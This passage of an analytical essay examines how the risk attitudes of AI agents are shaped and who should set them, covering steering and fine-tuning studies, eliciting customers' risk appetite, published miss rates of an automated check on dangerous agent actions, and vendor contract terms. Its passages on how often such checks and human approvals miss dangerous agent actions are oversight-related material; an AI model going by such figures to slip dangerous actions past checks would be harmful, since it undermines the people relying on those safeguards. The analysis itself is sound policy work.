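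Wang and colleagues retrained their models on financial bets. When they gave the models a questionnaire covering five areas of life, attitudes to financial risk had changed most, while attitudes to health, ethical, social and recreational risks had changed much less. A retailer that trained its agent on lotteries might therefore find it more careful about investments but no more careful about deletions.

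Dhoot and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training on a description of a character instead of on bets. They wanted an AI to prefer accepting a deal to gambling on rebellion if it had turned against its operators. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse", with a formula specifying how risk-averse, and gave them to one copy of a model as instructions. They then trained a second copy, without the instructions, to respond as the first would across 960 everyday decisions, from personal finance to handling incidents.

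All four models followed the description while it was in the prompt. After training, the two Gemma models behaved almost the same way without the description, but the two Qwen models had learned much less of that behavior. Character training had its clearest advantage over training on bets when the researchers changed the question format, and only for Qwen. On those tests, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on bets. For Gemma, training on bets worked as well or better.

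Two of the results should worry a deployer. Most of the bets involved the agent's own money, and the attitude carried over only weakly to a user's money, which is what a company cares about. As side effects, training strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards and led the largest Gemma model to turn down reasonable gambles when the choice was close.

A more direct method edits the model's internal activity as it runs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) applies this method to Gemma 2 (9B). The researchers had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles and looked for the pattern of activity that tracked its preferences. Adding that pattern made the model choose riskier options, and subtracting it made it choose safer ones.

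It also changed how dangerous the model rated 150 real-world activities. Wang and colleagues' most risk-seeking model likewise gave the lowest ratings of risk. A deployer that wants a bolder agent presumably wants it to estimate the danger accurately and accept more of it, but these methods may produce an agent that underestimates the danger. Zhu and colleagues found that ratings responded best to changes early in the model's processing and choices responded best to later changes, so one may be changeable without the other.

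| Method | Effect on risk attitude | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Right direction, unpredictable amount; lost if the prompt is dropped | The prompt |
| Example choices in the prompt | No better match to a precise target | The prompt |
| Further training | Close match on similar bets, uneven elsewhere | The model's weights, or a training service from the developer |
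| Editing internal activity | Strong in small open models, but may also change perceived danger | The weights and control of the running model |

The developer of a proprietary model normally keeps the weights, the numbers that training produces, private. A deployer using such a model can change the prompt, as far as the product allows, but cannot edit the model's internal activity, and can train the model further only if the developer offers that as a service. A vendor that builds its agent on another company's proprietary model faces much the same limits. A deployer using an open-weight model could use all four methods, but would need the skill to check for side effects.

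### Measuring the customer's attitude

Training an agent to match its customer's attitude to risk requires knowing that attitude. Wang and colleagues assume that a survey of the person or company using the model would reveal it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) show why this is harder than it sounds in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI-funded report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

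The standard way to measure people's attitudes to risk in economics is to offer them a series of choices between lotteries. In one well-known version, Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person switches from A to B at the fifth choice, and a risk-averse person switches later. The method gives a precise answer and suits the way developers already train models on people's choices between options.

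Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on people's choices between lotteries when the lotteries are hypothetical. People are more risk-averse when they will actually receive the winnings. They also become more cautious as the stakes rise, but only when the money is real, so hypothetical answers are most misleading for large losses. Different lottery methods even give different results for which of two people is more cautious. Answers also shift with the size of the payoffs, the probabilities, and whether the question describes an outcome as a gain or a loss. Buchanan and Foster found much the same problem in models. Fitting such a model to a customer's unstable answers would give a precise number that means very little.

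Asking people bluntly how willing they are to take risks seems to work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and their answers predicted how they behaved in experiments with real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using a question like this to sort users into five classes, from extremely risk-averse to extremely risk-loving, and giving each class a ready-made agent. For example, a travel agent for the most cautious class would get its users to the airport six hours before an international flight, while one for the boldest class would allow one hour. Each agent could then adjust to its user within one field, without applying what it learned about flights to investments.

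This last restriction matters because a person's attitude to risk differs between areas of life. In the German research, people's answers about driving, health, money and other areas correlated at only about 0.5. The proposal as a whole is untested, and its authors call for more research.

A customer's profile is a poor basis for guessing its attitude to risk. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people. One model classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. On a harder lottery task, neither model distinguished significantly between men and women or between age groups. A vendor that guessed a company's attitude from its industry and size could stereotype it in the same way.

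A coarse measure of risk attitude may be good enough for setting an agent's block threshold. If Deployer B from the earlier example weighs its large loss at double the dollar value, its threshold halves. But B's threshold is already about a thousand times lower than Deployer A's because B has much more to lose. Misjudging a firm's risk attitude by one class would probably do less damage than misjudging the value of its data.

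### Using a company's written risk appetite

Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote about individual users. A company has no single attitude to elicit, since its engineer, finance director and board may answer differently. But it may have a written risk appetite statement. Like the blunt question, the statement doesn't require anyone to imagine a lottery, and it can set different tolerances for customer records and test systems. It also has the board's authority rather than that of the employee who set up the agent.

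It is still a stated preference, though, and companies do not always act on theirs. Rittenberg and Martens describe a division that broke its own company's policy because it did not understand the policy's purpose. That division would have given a misleading answer to any survey. Past decisions are a useful check, because how much a manager may spend without a second signature, or which system changes need approval, shows what the company has accepted in practice.

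"Low appetite for data loss" is no more precise than one of the five classes. A written tolerance is much more useful because a deployer can turn it into a requirement for the agent. Suppose the retailer accepts an average of one harmful deletion a year, and its agent attempts 20,000 annually, of which 20 would do harm. The automated check then has to catch 19 of the 20, a false negative rate of at most 5%. Anthropic published a rate of 17% for its full check, at which the retailer should expect more than three harmful deletions a year. The stricter first stage, at 6.6%, would still let through slightly more than one.

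The retailer can do this calculation without measuring anyone's attitude to risk, but it needs an estimate of how many deletions would be harmful and an error rate that holds for its own systems. The limit also doesn't set how many needless blocks the retailer would accept to stay within it, which the board has probably never considered.

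## Whether an agent should follow its customer's attitude to risk or its maker's

If a company has never considered how cautious its agent should be, the vendor's defaults largely determine how cautious it is. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the agent's role, for which Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A proxy acts in its user's place and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good results, so its developer may set its attitude to risk, or limit the choice of attitudes, in whatever way produces them. By "developer" they mean whoever designs the agent, which for a finished product is mainly the vendor.

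Among human helpers, they count attorneys and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. The distinction depends on whether other people treat the helper's actions as the client's own. An agent that negotiates with the retailer's suppliers is therefore a proxy, because a supplier will treat a reckless offer as the retailer's. An agent that clears out unused databases is closer to a tool. The same product may do both jobs, so one answer may not suit the whole product.

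It also matters whether the customer cares about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins. The client has lost nothing of value if they were cautious only to have enough money, but if they object to the gamble itself, the adviser did harm even though the bet paid off. Thoma's survey of this debate, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), finds the case for copying the client's attitude strong if the client objects to the gamble itself, and doubtful if caution is only a means to an end.

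A company feels no dread before a gamble, so its attitude to risk is probably a means to an end, which seems to favour the tool model. But when a board approves a risk appetite, it also decides how people should act for the company. The survey considers a similar idea about individuals, that an attitude to risk is like a resolution, but questions whether it binds anyone else. A cautious person might be happy to have a bolder helper. This objection is weaker for a company, because a board's resolution is meant for the people who act for it.

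### Seven ways to divide the choice

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven designs, which the table arranges from least to most control by the developer. The company examples are hypothetical.

| Design | Where the attitude to risk comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | The agent predicts what its user would do | A purchasing agent accepts the same delivery risks as the buyers whose past orders it learned from |
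| Deference with guardrails | The user, unless the user's attitude is unreasonable | The same agent follows the buyers but never pays a new supplier in full in advance |
| Partly adjustable default | The vendor's starting point, which the customer can move some of the way | A refund agent starts out risk-neutral, and a retailer makes it slightly more cautious |
| Calibration by group | The attitude common among similar users | A vendor gives hospitals a stricter agent than advertising firms |
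| Menu | The customer's choice among several fixed profiles | A bank picks the "cautious" version of a bookkeeping agent |
| Fixed by domain | The vendor, separately for each kind of task | For every customer, the agent is stricter about large payments than about booking rooms |
| One fixed profile | The vendor, for everything | Every customer's agent has the same attitude to payments, deletions and emails |

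Real products mix these designs. Claude Code's customers choose from a menu of modes and can edit the list of forbidden actions, but Anthropic largely determines how much doubt is enough to stop an action.

Pure deference is the hardest design to build, because the known ways of changing a model's attitude to risk are unreliable. An agent could instead learn a company's attitude from what the agent's users do, but Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, probably often out of habit. An agent that learned from those approvals would copy the habit rather than the company's attitude to risk.

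The menu has a precedent in the portfolios that investment firms offer to ordinary savers. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce three from the broker Charles Schwab, with their hypothetical performance from 1970 to 2014:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Average yearly return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

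Experts design the portfolios and leave out extremes such as all stocks, and savers need to compare only a few numbers. American rules also require workplace retirement plans to show returns over one, five and ten years next to a market benchmark. Clatterbuck and colleagues would like agents to come with similar records. For a menu of AI travel agents, these might include the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports.

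A vendor could do much the same for a check on deletions. Anthropic has published error rates for a strict version of its check (the first stage alone) and a looser one (both stages), but gives customers only the looser one.

But agents differ from portfolios in important ways. A portfolio earns the same return for everyone who holds it, whereas a check's error rates depend on the customer's systems. Savers can see from the table how much they might lose, but a deployer has to work out what a 17% miss rate would cost it. Track records are also more useful for tools than for proxies, because the more closely a vendor fits an agent to one customer, the less can be learned from other customers' experience about how it will perform.

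### The case for deployers

The argument for letting the deployer decide has three premises: the deployer knows what a loss would cost, bears that loss, and is entitled to choose its own risks.

The premise about knowledge is largely true, since only the retailer can find out whether its finance department still opens the old archive. But a company can know the cost of each loss and still choose badly over thousands of decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept a hundred of them. The average gain is $125 a toss, and the chance of ending up behind falls from 50% with one toss to about 7% with a hundred. Savers who choose the safest investment every time will probably retire with less, which is one reason financial advisers offer investment packages. A retailer that judges each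 deletion separately could be too cautious in the same way. It can avoid this by limiting harmful deletions per year, so the objection doesn't show that the vendor should decide.

A party that bears a loss has a reason to weigh it properly. A vendor has a reason to set the risk tolerance too loosely if it loses nothing when a customer's database disappears but sells more when its agent interrupts people less. However, an agent's mistakes can also hurt the deployer's customers, suppliers and staff, and the vendor's reputation, so bearing part of the loss is a reason to let a party decide about that part only.

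The claim that companies may choose their own risks is essentially an objection to paternalism. A company may, for example, keep its only copy of its records on one disk. But Thoma (2022) notes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. The right to take a risk also doesn't include a right to other people's help. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. A vendor may likewise refuse to sell an agent that deletes live databases without any check.

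A vendor's refusal matters little if the customer can run the command itself or buy from a competitor, but it matters more if a few vendors supply nearly everyone and all refuse the same thing. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a handful of companies could end up making decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

### The case for vendors

Vendors can also argue that they should set an agent's risk tolerance. They see failures across many customers and share responsibility for what they design, and customers make mistakes in setting up and supervising agents.

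A vendor sees rare failures across thousands of customers, which helps it estimate the probability of harm but not how much a particular customer would lose. This is a stronger reason for the vendor to publish error rates than to set the risk threshold.

Thoma gives a different reason for taking the wider view, based on the attitude to risk itself. Suppose an automated rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator facing this choice once might reasonably prefer the certain rescue. A designer setting the rule for a hundred such choices would save 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue, or about 150 on average by always choosing the gamble, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an agent should be risk-neutral when it acts for its designer, but should sometimes be risk-averse, or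 at least have a setting for risk aversion, when it acts for its user.

Thoma's calculation assumes that the hundred outcomes are independent. If a shared fault could make all the risky rescues fail together, always choosing the risky rescue could mean a 50% chance of saving nobody. Agents built on the same model share its faults, so many of a vendor's customers may suffer losses at the same time.

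Adding up the results also hides who loses. In the earlier example, the loose setting produces the smaller total loss if the vendor has enough customers like Deployer A, which has low-value test data. But A's savings don't compensate Deployer B for its lost records. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) allows people to accept a worse result in one possible future in exchange for a better one in another, because they would suffer the worse result themselves, but we are not free to make the same trade between two different people.

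A large deployer, however, can legitimately consider its own decisions together. The small losses from 20,000 deletions a year roughly average out, so the retailer should be close to risk-neutral about them whoever sets the threshold. Buchak explains in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) that differences in attitude to risk matter most when a choice happens only once and the worst outcome is far worse than the others. The vendor and deployer therefore have little reason to disagree about routine actions. They may well disagree about an action that could destroy B's only records, and the vendor's average over many customers doesn't help B in that case.

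A more practical argument for vendor control is that customers make mistakes. The evidence includes the 97% approval rate and an Anthropic study in which testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the designer of a system can make its supervisors careless. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a 2018 case in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged only the test driver, who later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Federal investigators said the probable cause was that the driver was distracted by a phone, but they also criticized Uber's safety culture and found that an automatic braking system Uber had disabled would probably have prevented the crash.

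Uber's own system waited a second before braking hard, partly to avoid stopping for false alarms. Uber had accepted a greater risk of collision in exchange, and relied on the driver to catch what the software missed. The driver had covered the route more than 70 times. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it sounded an alert, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Careless approvals are a good reason not to rely on approvals, but they don't show that the vendor should choose the risk tolerance. A security team that spends a week writing its company's rules has much more time to weigh the risks than an engineer answering a fiftieth prompt. The vendor of an office agent also decides how many prompts people see and how much each one explains.

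Clatterbuck and colleagues begin the argument from shared responsibility with a comparison they take from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. If an adult gets a child to rob a bank, most of the blame belongs to the adult who planned and supervised it, even if the child held the gun. Similarly, the people who design and supervise an agent are partly responsible for what it does. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted some responsibility. Clatterbuck and colleagues think this was right if Google, rather than the passenger, was monitoring the car.

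If a vendor is partly responsible for its agents, regardless of its legal liability for damages, it should have some say, though not necessarily the final say, in the risks they take. Shared responsibility also limits what a vendor can ask of its customers. Thoma finds it unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they couldn't control and that make sense only when added up over many users. A vendor that chooses a looser setting because it works best across all its customers can't fairly blame Deployer B for the lost records.

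### What to assume about an unknown customer

A vendor has to choose a default before it knows who will use the agent. For such choices, Buchak proposes that someone deciding for other people should use those people's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that a reasonable person could have.

In Buchak's example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. This holds even if all the passengers would have preferred to ride without seatbelts.

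The principle allows some risk of the worst outcome if that outcome is unlikely enough. Buchak describes an acquaintance whose sore shoulder may be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice is safer but less useful. You should choose ice if the two injuries are equally likely, but heat if a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

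Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that it is about as cautious as one can reasonably be to give the worse half of the possible outcomes five times the weight of the better half. One formula that comes close gives the best share *s* of outcomes a weight of *s*^2.5 instead of *s*. Now apply this to a deletion with probability *p* of doing harm. The harmless outcome gets a weight of (1 − *p*)^2.5, so the loss gets

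1 − (1 − *p*)^2.5 ≈ 2.5*p* when *p* is small.

The loss counts about 2.5 times as much as it would for a risk-neutral company, so the block threshold falls to about 40% of its former level. For Deployer A it falls from about 1% to 0.4%, and for Deployer B from about 0.001% to 0.0004%.

A customer's attitude to risk again matters much less than what the customer stands to lose, which the vendor also doesn't know. Buchak's principle covers unknown attitudes to risk but not unknown tastes. If you don't know whether a friend prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, you may pick either. But Buchak says that if people who dislike chocolate really hate it, chocolate is the risky choice and you should buy vanilla. By the same reasoning, a loose setting is the risky choice for a customer who might be either A or B. With the weighting above, the strict setting is the better default for a single deletion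 unless customers like A outnumber those like B by more than about 330 to 1, compared with about 110 to 1 for a risk-neutral vendor.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that lost opportunities are losses too. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client reduces the chance of losing the client's savings, but also the chance of a large gain. The client values future income the same way as existing savings and can reasonably complain about losing a chance at it. In their view, treating the missed gain as much less important than a loss of savings already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

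Buchak admits she does not know why people may complain about one and not the other, but says this is in fact how we judge choices made for others. Her earlier paper argues that a worse result needs a stronger justification than a better one, which nearly restates the principle.

For agents, the objection is most serious when doing nothing is dangerous. A default that blocks more actions is not always more cautious. If the retailer's checkout system fails at midnight and the agent won't restart it because a restart might lose a few orders, the retailer may lose sales until morning. A needless block is very expensive here, so the threshold for blocking should be higher.

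Philosophers disagree about how far the principle extends. The survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports Luc Bovens's argument that you may choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, even if you know their attitude, because you would feel responsible for a bad result. A vendor worried about bad publicity could use this argument to overrule a bold customer. But the survey points out that if choosers may pick the attitude, they could also pick a bolder one. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to using the principle to require caution in decisions that mainly affect future people. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) closely linked making risky choices for one person to distributing benefits and burdens among many, and offered a single framework for known and unknown risk attitudes.

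A vendor's staff shouldn't simply trust their sense of what customers would want, either. The survey cites a meta-analysis which found that people's predictions of what another person would choose had little relation to what they chose on that person's behalf. They were sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less.

Buchak's principle, if right, supports a cautious default that customers can change. It doesn't support a setting fixed by the vendor, because under the principle a vendor that knows a customer's attitude to risk should follow it. It also doesn't necessarily count against Anthropic's switch to auto mode, which may be the more cautious default if the classifier catches more dangerous actions than people do. But the principle does count against giving a customer like B only the looser version of the check.

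A customer that leaves a default unchanged may never have looked at the setting, so the vendor learns little about its attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the agent could find out more after a bad outcome by telling the user how likely that outcome was (say, 20%) and asking whether the user still wants it to make such decisions.

### An employee bolder than the employer

The proxy model is simplest when the agent has one user. In a company, the person instructing the agent may want to take more risk than the company does. The retailer's engineer saves ten minutes each time the agent skips a check, but the retailer bears the loss if the finance archive disappears. An agent that copied the engineer's attitude to risk would represent the engineer when it should represent the retailer.

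The argument for letting deployers decide supports the employer here. The retailer bears the loss, and the engineer has only the authority over its data that the retailer has delegated, just as a manager can spend only up to a limit. The vendor's part is to enforce the employer's limit. Claude Cowork's rule that the more restrictive setting applies does this better than Claude Code's rules, which let a developer's exception override some of the company's blocks.

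The engineer may still know things that the board doesn't, for example that a particular database holds only test data. The agent should use that information to estimate the likelihood or size of a loss, but it doesn't change how much risk the company accepts. A good design would therefore let the engineer identify a database as disposable, but wouldn't let the engineer tell the agent to be less careful in general.

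The employer can also be at fault. If the retailer sets deadlines that staff can meet only by skipping checks, then blames the engineer who skipped one, it treats the engineer much as Uber treated its test driver.

### A risk that falls on the deployer's customers

Suppose the retailer uses an agent to merge duplicate customer accounts. A wrong merge costs the retailer $20 in support time and the shopper $400 in lost store credit and warranty records. Blocking a harmless merge costs the retailer $5. If the retailer counts only its own losses, the agent should block a merge when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. Counting the shopper's losses too lowers that threshold to about 1.2%, and the most cautious reasonable weighting lowers it further, to about 0.5%. The threshold therefore depends far more on whose losses are counted than on whose attitude to risk the agent follows.

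None of the three premises in the deployer's favour holds for the shopper's part of the loss. The retailer may not know what the records are worth to the shopper, it doesn't bear that loss, and the risk isn't its own. The vendor is only slightly better placed, because it may have seen similar mistakes at other companies and it shares responsibility for the design. But it doesn't bear the shopper's loss either, and the retailer pays for the product.

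The retailer's consent isn't enough, because a company can't accept a risk for people who haven't authorised it to. Buchak examines this problem in climate policy, where people alive today choose risks for people not yet born. A smaller group may decide for a larger one if the larger group has agreed, or if the smaller group is representative of it in the relevant way. The retailer's board meets neither condition, because shoppers didn't elect it and nobody chose its members to reflect shoppers' attitudes to risk.

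A shopper who accepts the retailer's terms of service to buy a kettle has not knowingly accepted that an agent may merge accounts when there is nearly a one-in-five chance of a mistake, although the retailer might cite those terms in reply. Other people, such as a stranger who receives someone else's invoice, have no contract with the retailer.

Requiring consent from everyone would go too far, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote an alternative from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who considers a risk acceptable only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Shoppers may gain from faster service and lower prices, so they could reasonably accept some mistakes. But they would have little reason to accept the 20% threshold, because just below it the retailer would impose an average loss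 of nearly $80 on a shopper to avoid the risk of a needless $5 block.

Buchak reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If one group is larger than another and a decision affects it more, its preferences should carry at least as much weight. Shoppers outnumber the retailer's owners and managers, and a shopper loses twenty times as much as the retailer from each wrong merge. Under Buchak's principle, the retailer should also assume that shoppers are cautious, since nobody knows their attitudes to risk.

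A retailer that wanted to protect its shoppers might still hesitate if its competitors weren't protecting theirs. Thoma describes the same problem with self-driving cars, where each owner may choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer everyone to choose a more altruistic one. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare it to Chicago traffic, which sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the speed limit, so cautious drivers have to speed to keep up. Retailers could have good reason to accept a risk limit that none of them can loosen, as long as it applies to their competitors too. A vendor can impose such a limit only on its own customers, and may lose some of them to a less strict rival.

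## How contracts move the loss to the deployer, and how that affects the vendor's choice

A vendor that loosens its agent's checks to keep customers risks much less than those customers do, because its contracts leave them with most of the resulting losses. The standard business terms of three large vendors are worded differently but have largely the same effect.

### What the standard terms provide

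Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which apply to both business and personal accounts, customers decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give an agent and are responsible for what it does on their behalf. They must also supervise it in a way "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the customer has to take the matter up with its bank or payment provider.

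This is reasonable for access and instructions, which the deployer controls. But the same clause also covers a deletion that the vendor's check allowed, even though the deployer may have had no say in how much doubt the check required before blocking it.

The other two vendors use more general language. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer is responsible for "all activity under its account" and must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and need human review. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the "design, development and use" of any agent they create with its AI services, even if they start from a Microsoft template. Microsoft has revised this part of its terms four times since May and describes three of the revisions as clarifications (*Summary of Changes*, 2026).

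To recover a loss under the contract, a deployer usually has to show that the vendor broke a promise, and vendors promise little. Anthropic supplies its services "as is". In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation warns that the agent makes mistakes, a mistaken deletion may not break that promise. Microsoft promises in its customer agreement that each online service will meet its service-level agreement, which typically covers matters such as uptime.

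A deployer that proves a breach can recover losses from the vendor only up to the contract's liability cap, which all three vendors set at about what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If Deployer B, whose records are worth $500,000, pays $20,000 a year for its agent, it could recover at most 4% of its loss.

It might not get even that. Anthropic excludes indirect losses, which it says include lost data. Microsoft excludes "loss of business information" and business interruption, regardless of cause. OpenAI's exclusion mentions lost profits but not data, so B would have a better chance of recovering the cost of rebuilding its records, up to the cap. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the current OpenAI agreement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses.

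| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 text) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | Matches the documentation | Meets the service-level agreement |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' subscription fees for the product |
| Main exclusions | Indirect losses, including profits and data | Indirect losses, including profits | Indirect losses, profits, business information, interruption |
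| Cap lifted for gross negligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Its own data; breaches of the usage rules | Its own data and applications; breaches of the agreement | Its own data; use that breaks the law or "harms a third party" |

The last two rows describe indemnities, which are promises to defend the other party against outsiders' claims and pay what a court awards. The vendors' indemnities cover claims that the product or its output infringed copyright or similar rights. They don't cover a claim by a shopper whose account the retailer's agent wrongly merged with a stranger's.

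The indemnities that customers give vendors can cover such a claim. If the shopper sued Microsoft, the retailer would have to defend Microsoft under the clause on harm to third parties. It might have to do the same for OpenAI if it had built the agent into its own application. The retailer can recover at most $20,000 from its vendor, but neither vendor's cap applies to these indemnities, so the retailer may owe far more on the vendor's behalf.

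Microsoft shifts even more of the loss to the customer for uses where a failure could kill or injure someone or cause physical or environmental damage. The customer must cover all resulting claims without limit, including claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently. This could apply to an agent that runs a warehouse's machinery, but not to one that deletes a database.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set an even lower limit on its liability for beta and preview services, at $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. Auto mode was a research preview from March to July 2026, so this limit appears to have applied to the companies that tried it first.

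The vendor can also change the risk during the contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms let a customer leave if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", but an update that loosens a check so that it interrupts people less often would probably count as an improvement. Anthropic's customers may leave whenever they like, but neither right helps a company that hasn't noticed the change.

Many vendors build their agents on another company's model, so they are themselves customers under these terms. If a start-up sells the retailer a purchasing agent built on Claude and promises to cover up to $1 million of losses, it can recover no more than a year's fees from Anthropic. The start-up has to cover the rest itself, which gives it a good reason not to make the promise.

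Large buyers can get better terms. The US government version of OpenAI's agreement, approved in April 2026, drops the customer's indemnity and lifts the liability cap for deaths and injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence. It keeps the twelve-month cap for lost data and still makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Federal law restricts what agencies may agree to, so these concessions are weak evidence of what a large private company could negotiate.

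### The vendor's choice between two settings

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones. The vendor can ship a strict check or a loose one. The strict check has the error rates that Anthropic published for the first stage of its own check, and the loose one has the rates it published for the full check. Each needless block costs $5 and each miss costs $10,000.

| | Strict | Loose |
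|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 850 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed, on average | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Cost of blocks | $4,250 | $200 |
| Cost of misses | $6,600 | $17,000 |
| Total cost | $10,850 | $17,200 |
| Cost to a vendor that bears all the friction and 10% of the harm | $4,910 | $1,900 |

The strict setting costs $6,350 less overall than the loose one. But blocked actions bring the vendor complaints and cancelled subscriptions, while the deployer bears most of the harm. If the vendor bears the full cost of the blocks but only a tenth of the cost of the harm, it saves $3,010 by shipping the loose setting.

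If the vendor pays a share *s* of the harm, it prefers the strict setting when

4,250 + 6,600*s* < 200 + 17,000*s*, which means *s* > 4,050 / 10,400, or about 39%.

Under the standard terms, the vendor probably bears almost none of the loss from most mistakes, because the deployer has to prove a breach and then overcome the exclusions.

A cap gives the vendor even less reason for care than a fixed share would, because once losses exceed the cap under both settings, the vendor owes the same amount whichever one it ships. Suppose a customer that pays $20,000 a year has its agent attempt ten times as many actions. The customer would suffer about $66,000 of harm a year on the strict setting and $170,000 on the loose one. Even if the contract excluded none of this harm, the vendor would owe only the $20,000 cap in either case, and the loose setting would save it $40,500 in friction.

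These results are sensitive to the assumptions, especially the cost of a block. If the agent finds another way and the interruption costs ten cents, a vendor that bears even 1% of the harm prefers the strict setting. A vendor that bears 10% prefers it as long as a block costs less than about $1.28.

The vendor may also bear only part of the cost of friction, since some annoyed customers stay. If it bears half, the share of harm it must bear before it prefers the strict setting falls from 39% to about 19%. The vendor's choice is distorted only when it bears different shares of the two costs. If it bore the same share of both, however small, it would always choose the setting with the lower total cost.

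The miss rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real cases. If the true gap in miss rates between the settings were half as large, the strict setting would still cost less overall, at $10,850 against $12,000, but the vendor would choose it only if the vendor bore at least about 78% of the harm.

The share of dangerous actions could change which setting is better. With one dangerous action per 10,000 harmless ones instead of ten, the total costs are $4,910 for strict and $1,900 for loose, so loose is better for everyone. The vendor paying a tenth of the harm faced these same costs in the earlier case, so it behaves as though dangerous actions were a tenth as common as they are. An outsider who sees only that a vendor ships the loose setting therefore can't tell whether the vendor is neglecting its customers' losses or has good evidence that dangerous actions are rare.

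### Bargaining over the setting

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if two parties can bargain freely and at no cost, they will reach the cheapest arrangement overall whichever of them is legally liable, so liability affects only who pays whom.

In the example, the deployer bears 90% of the harm, which is $15,300 on the loose setting and $5,940 on the strict one. It would pay up to $9,360 for the strict setting, and the vendor would need at least $3,010 to supply it. Any price between those amounts leaves both better off. By this reasoning, a company like B shouldn't mind that the contract leaves it with the loss, as long as it can buy the stricter check.

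Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly, and here it faces several obstacles. B has to know that a stricter setting is possible and how many misses it would prevent. The vendor has to maintain and support a second version, which may not pay if few customers ask for it. Most small companies accept the standard terms without talking to anyone at the vendor who could change them. The shoppers whose accounts the retailer's agent merges can't take part, since they don't know about the check and each has only a few hundred dollars at stake.

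When bargaining fails, it matters who bears the loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that it should fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost, because that party will then take the precaution if it is worth taking. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test in a 1972 article, asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer.

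With agents, the deployer is usually better at comparing the costs, but only the vendor can act on that comparison by changing the check's threshold. If the vendor gave the deployer a choice of settings, the deployer could do both, and leaving the loss with the deployer would make much more sense.

Often each side can take a precaution that the other can't. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973), John Prather Brown showed why making one party pay for everything can fail in such cases. Suppose the deployer in the example can spend $300 on backups that reduce the cost of a wrong deletion from $10,000 to $1,000.

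| Total cost | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Without backups | $10,850 | $17,200 |
| With backups | $5,210 | $2,200 |

The cheapest combination is now backups with the loose setting, for a total of $2,200. The deployer pays for backups if it bears the loss from wrong deletions, and the vendor then ships the loose setting. If the vendor had to pay for every wrong deletion, the deployer would have no financial reason to make backups, and the vendor would ship the strict setting to protect itself, bringing the total to $10,850.

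This is the best economic argument for the vendors' terms. A deployer should bear the loss of data it could have cheaply copied, and B should perhaps not have kept its only copy of valuable records where an agent could access it.

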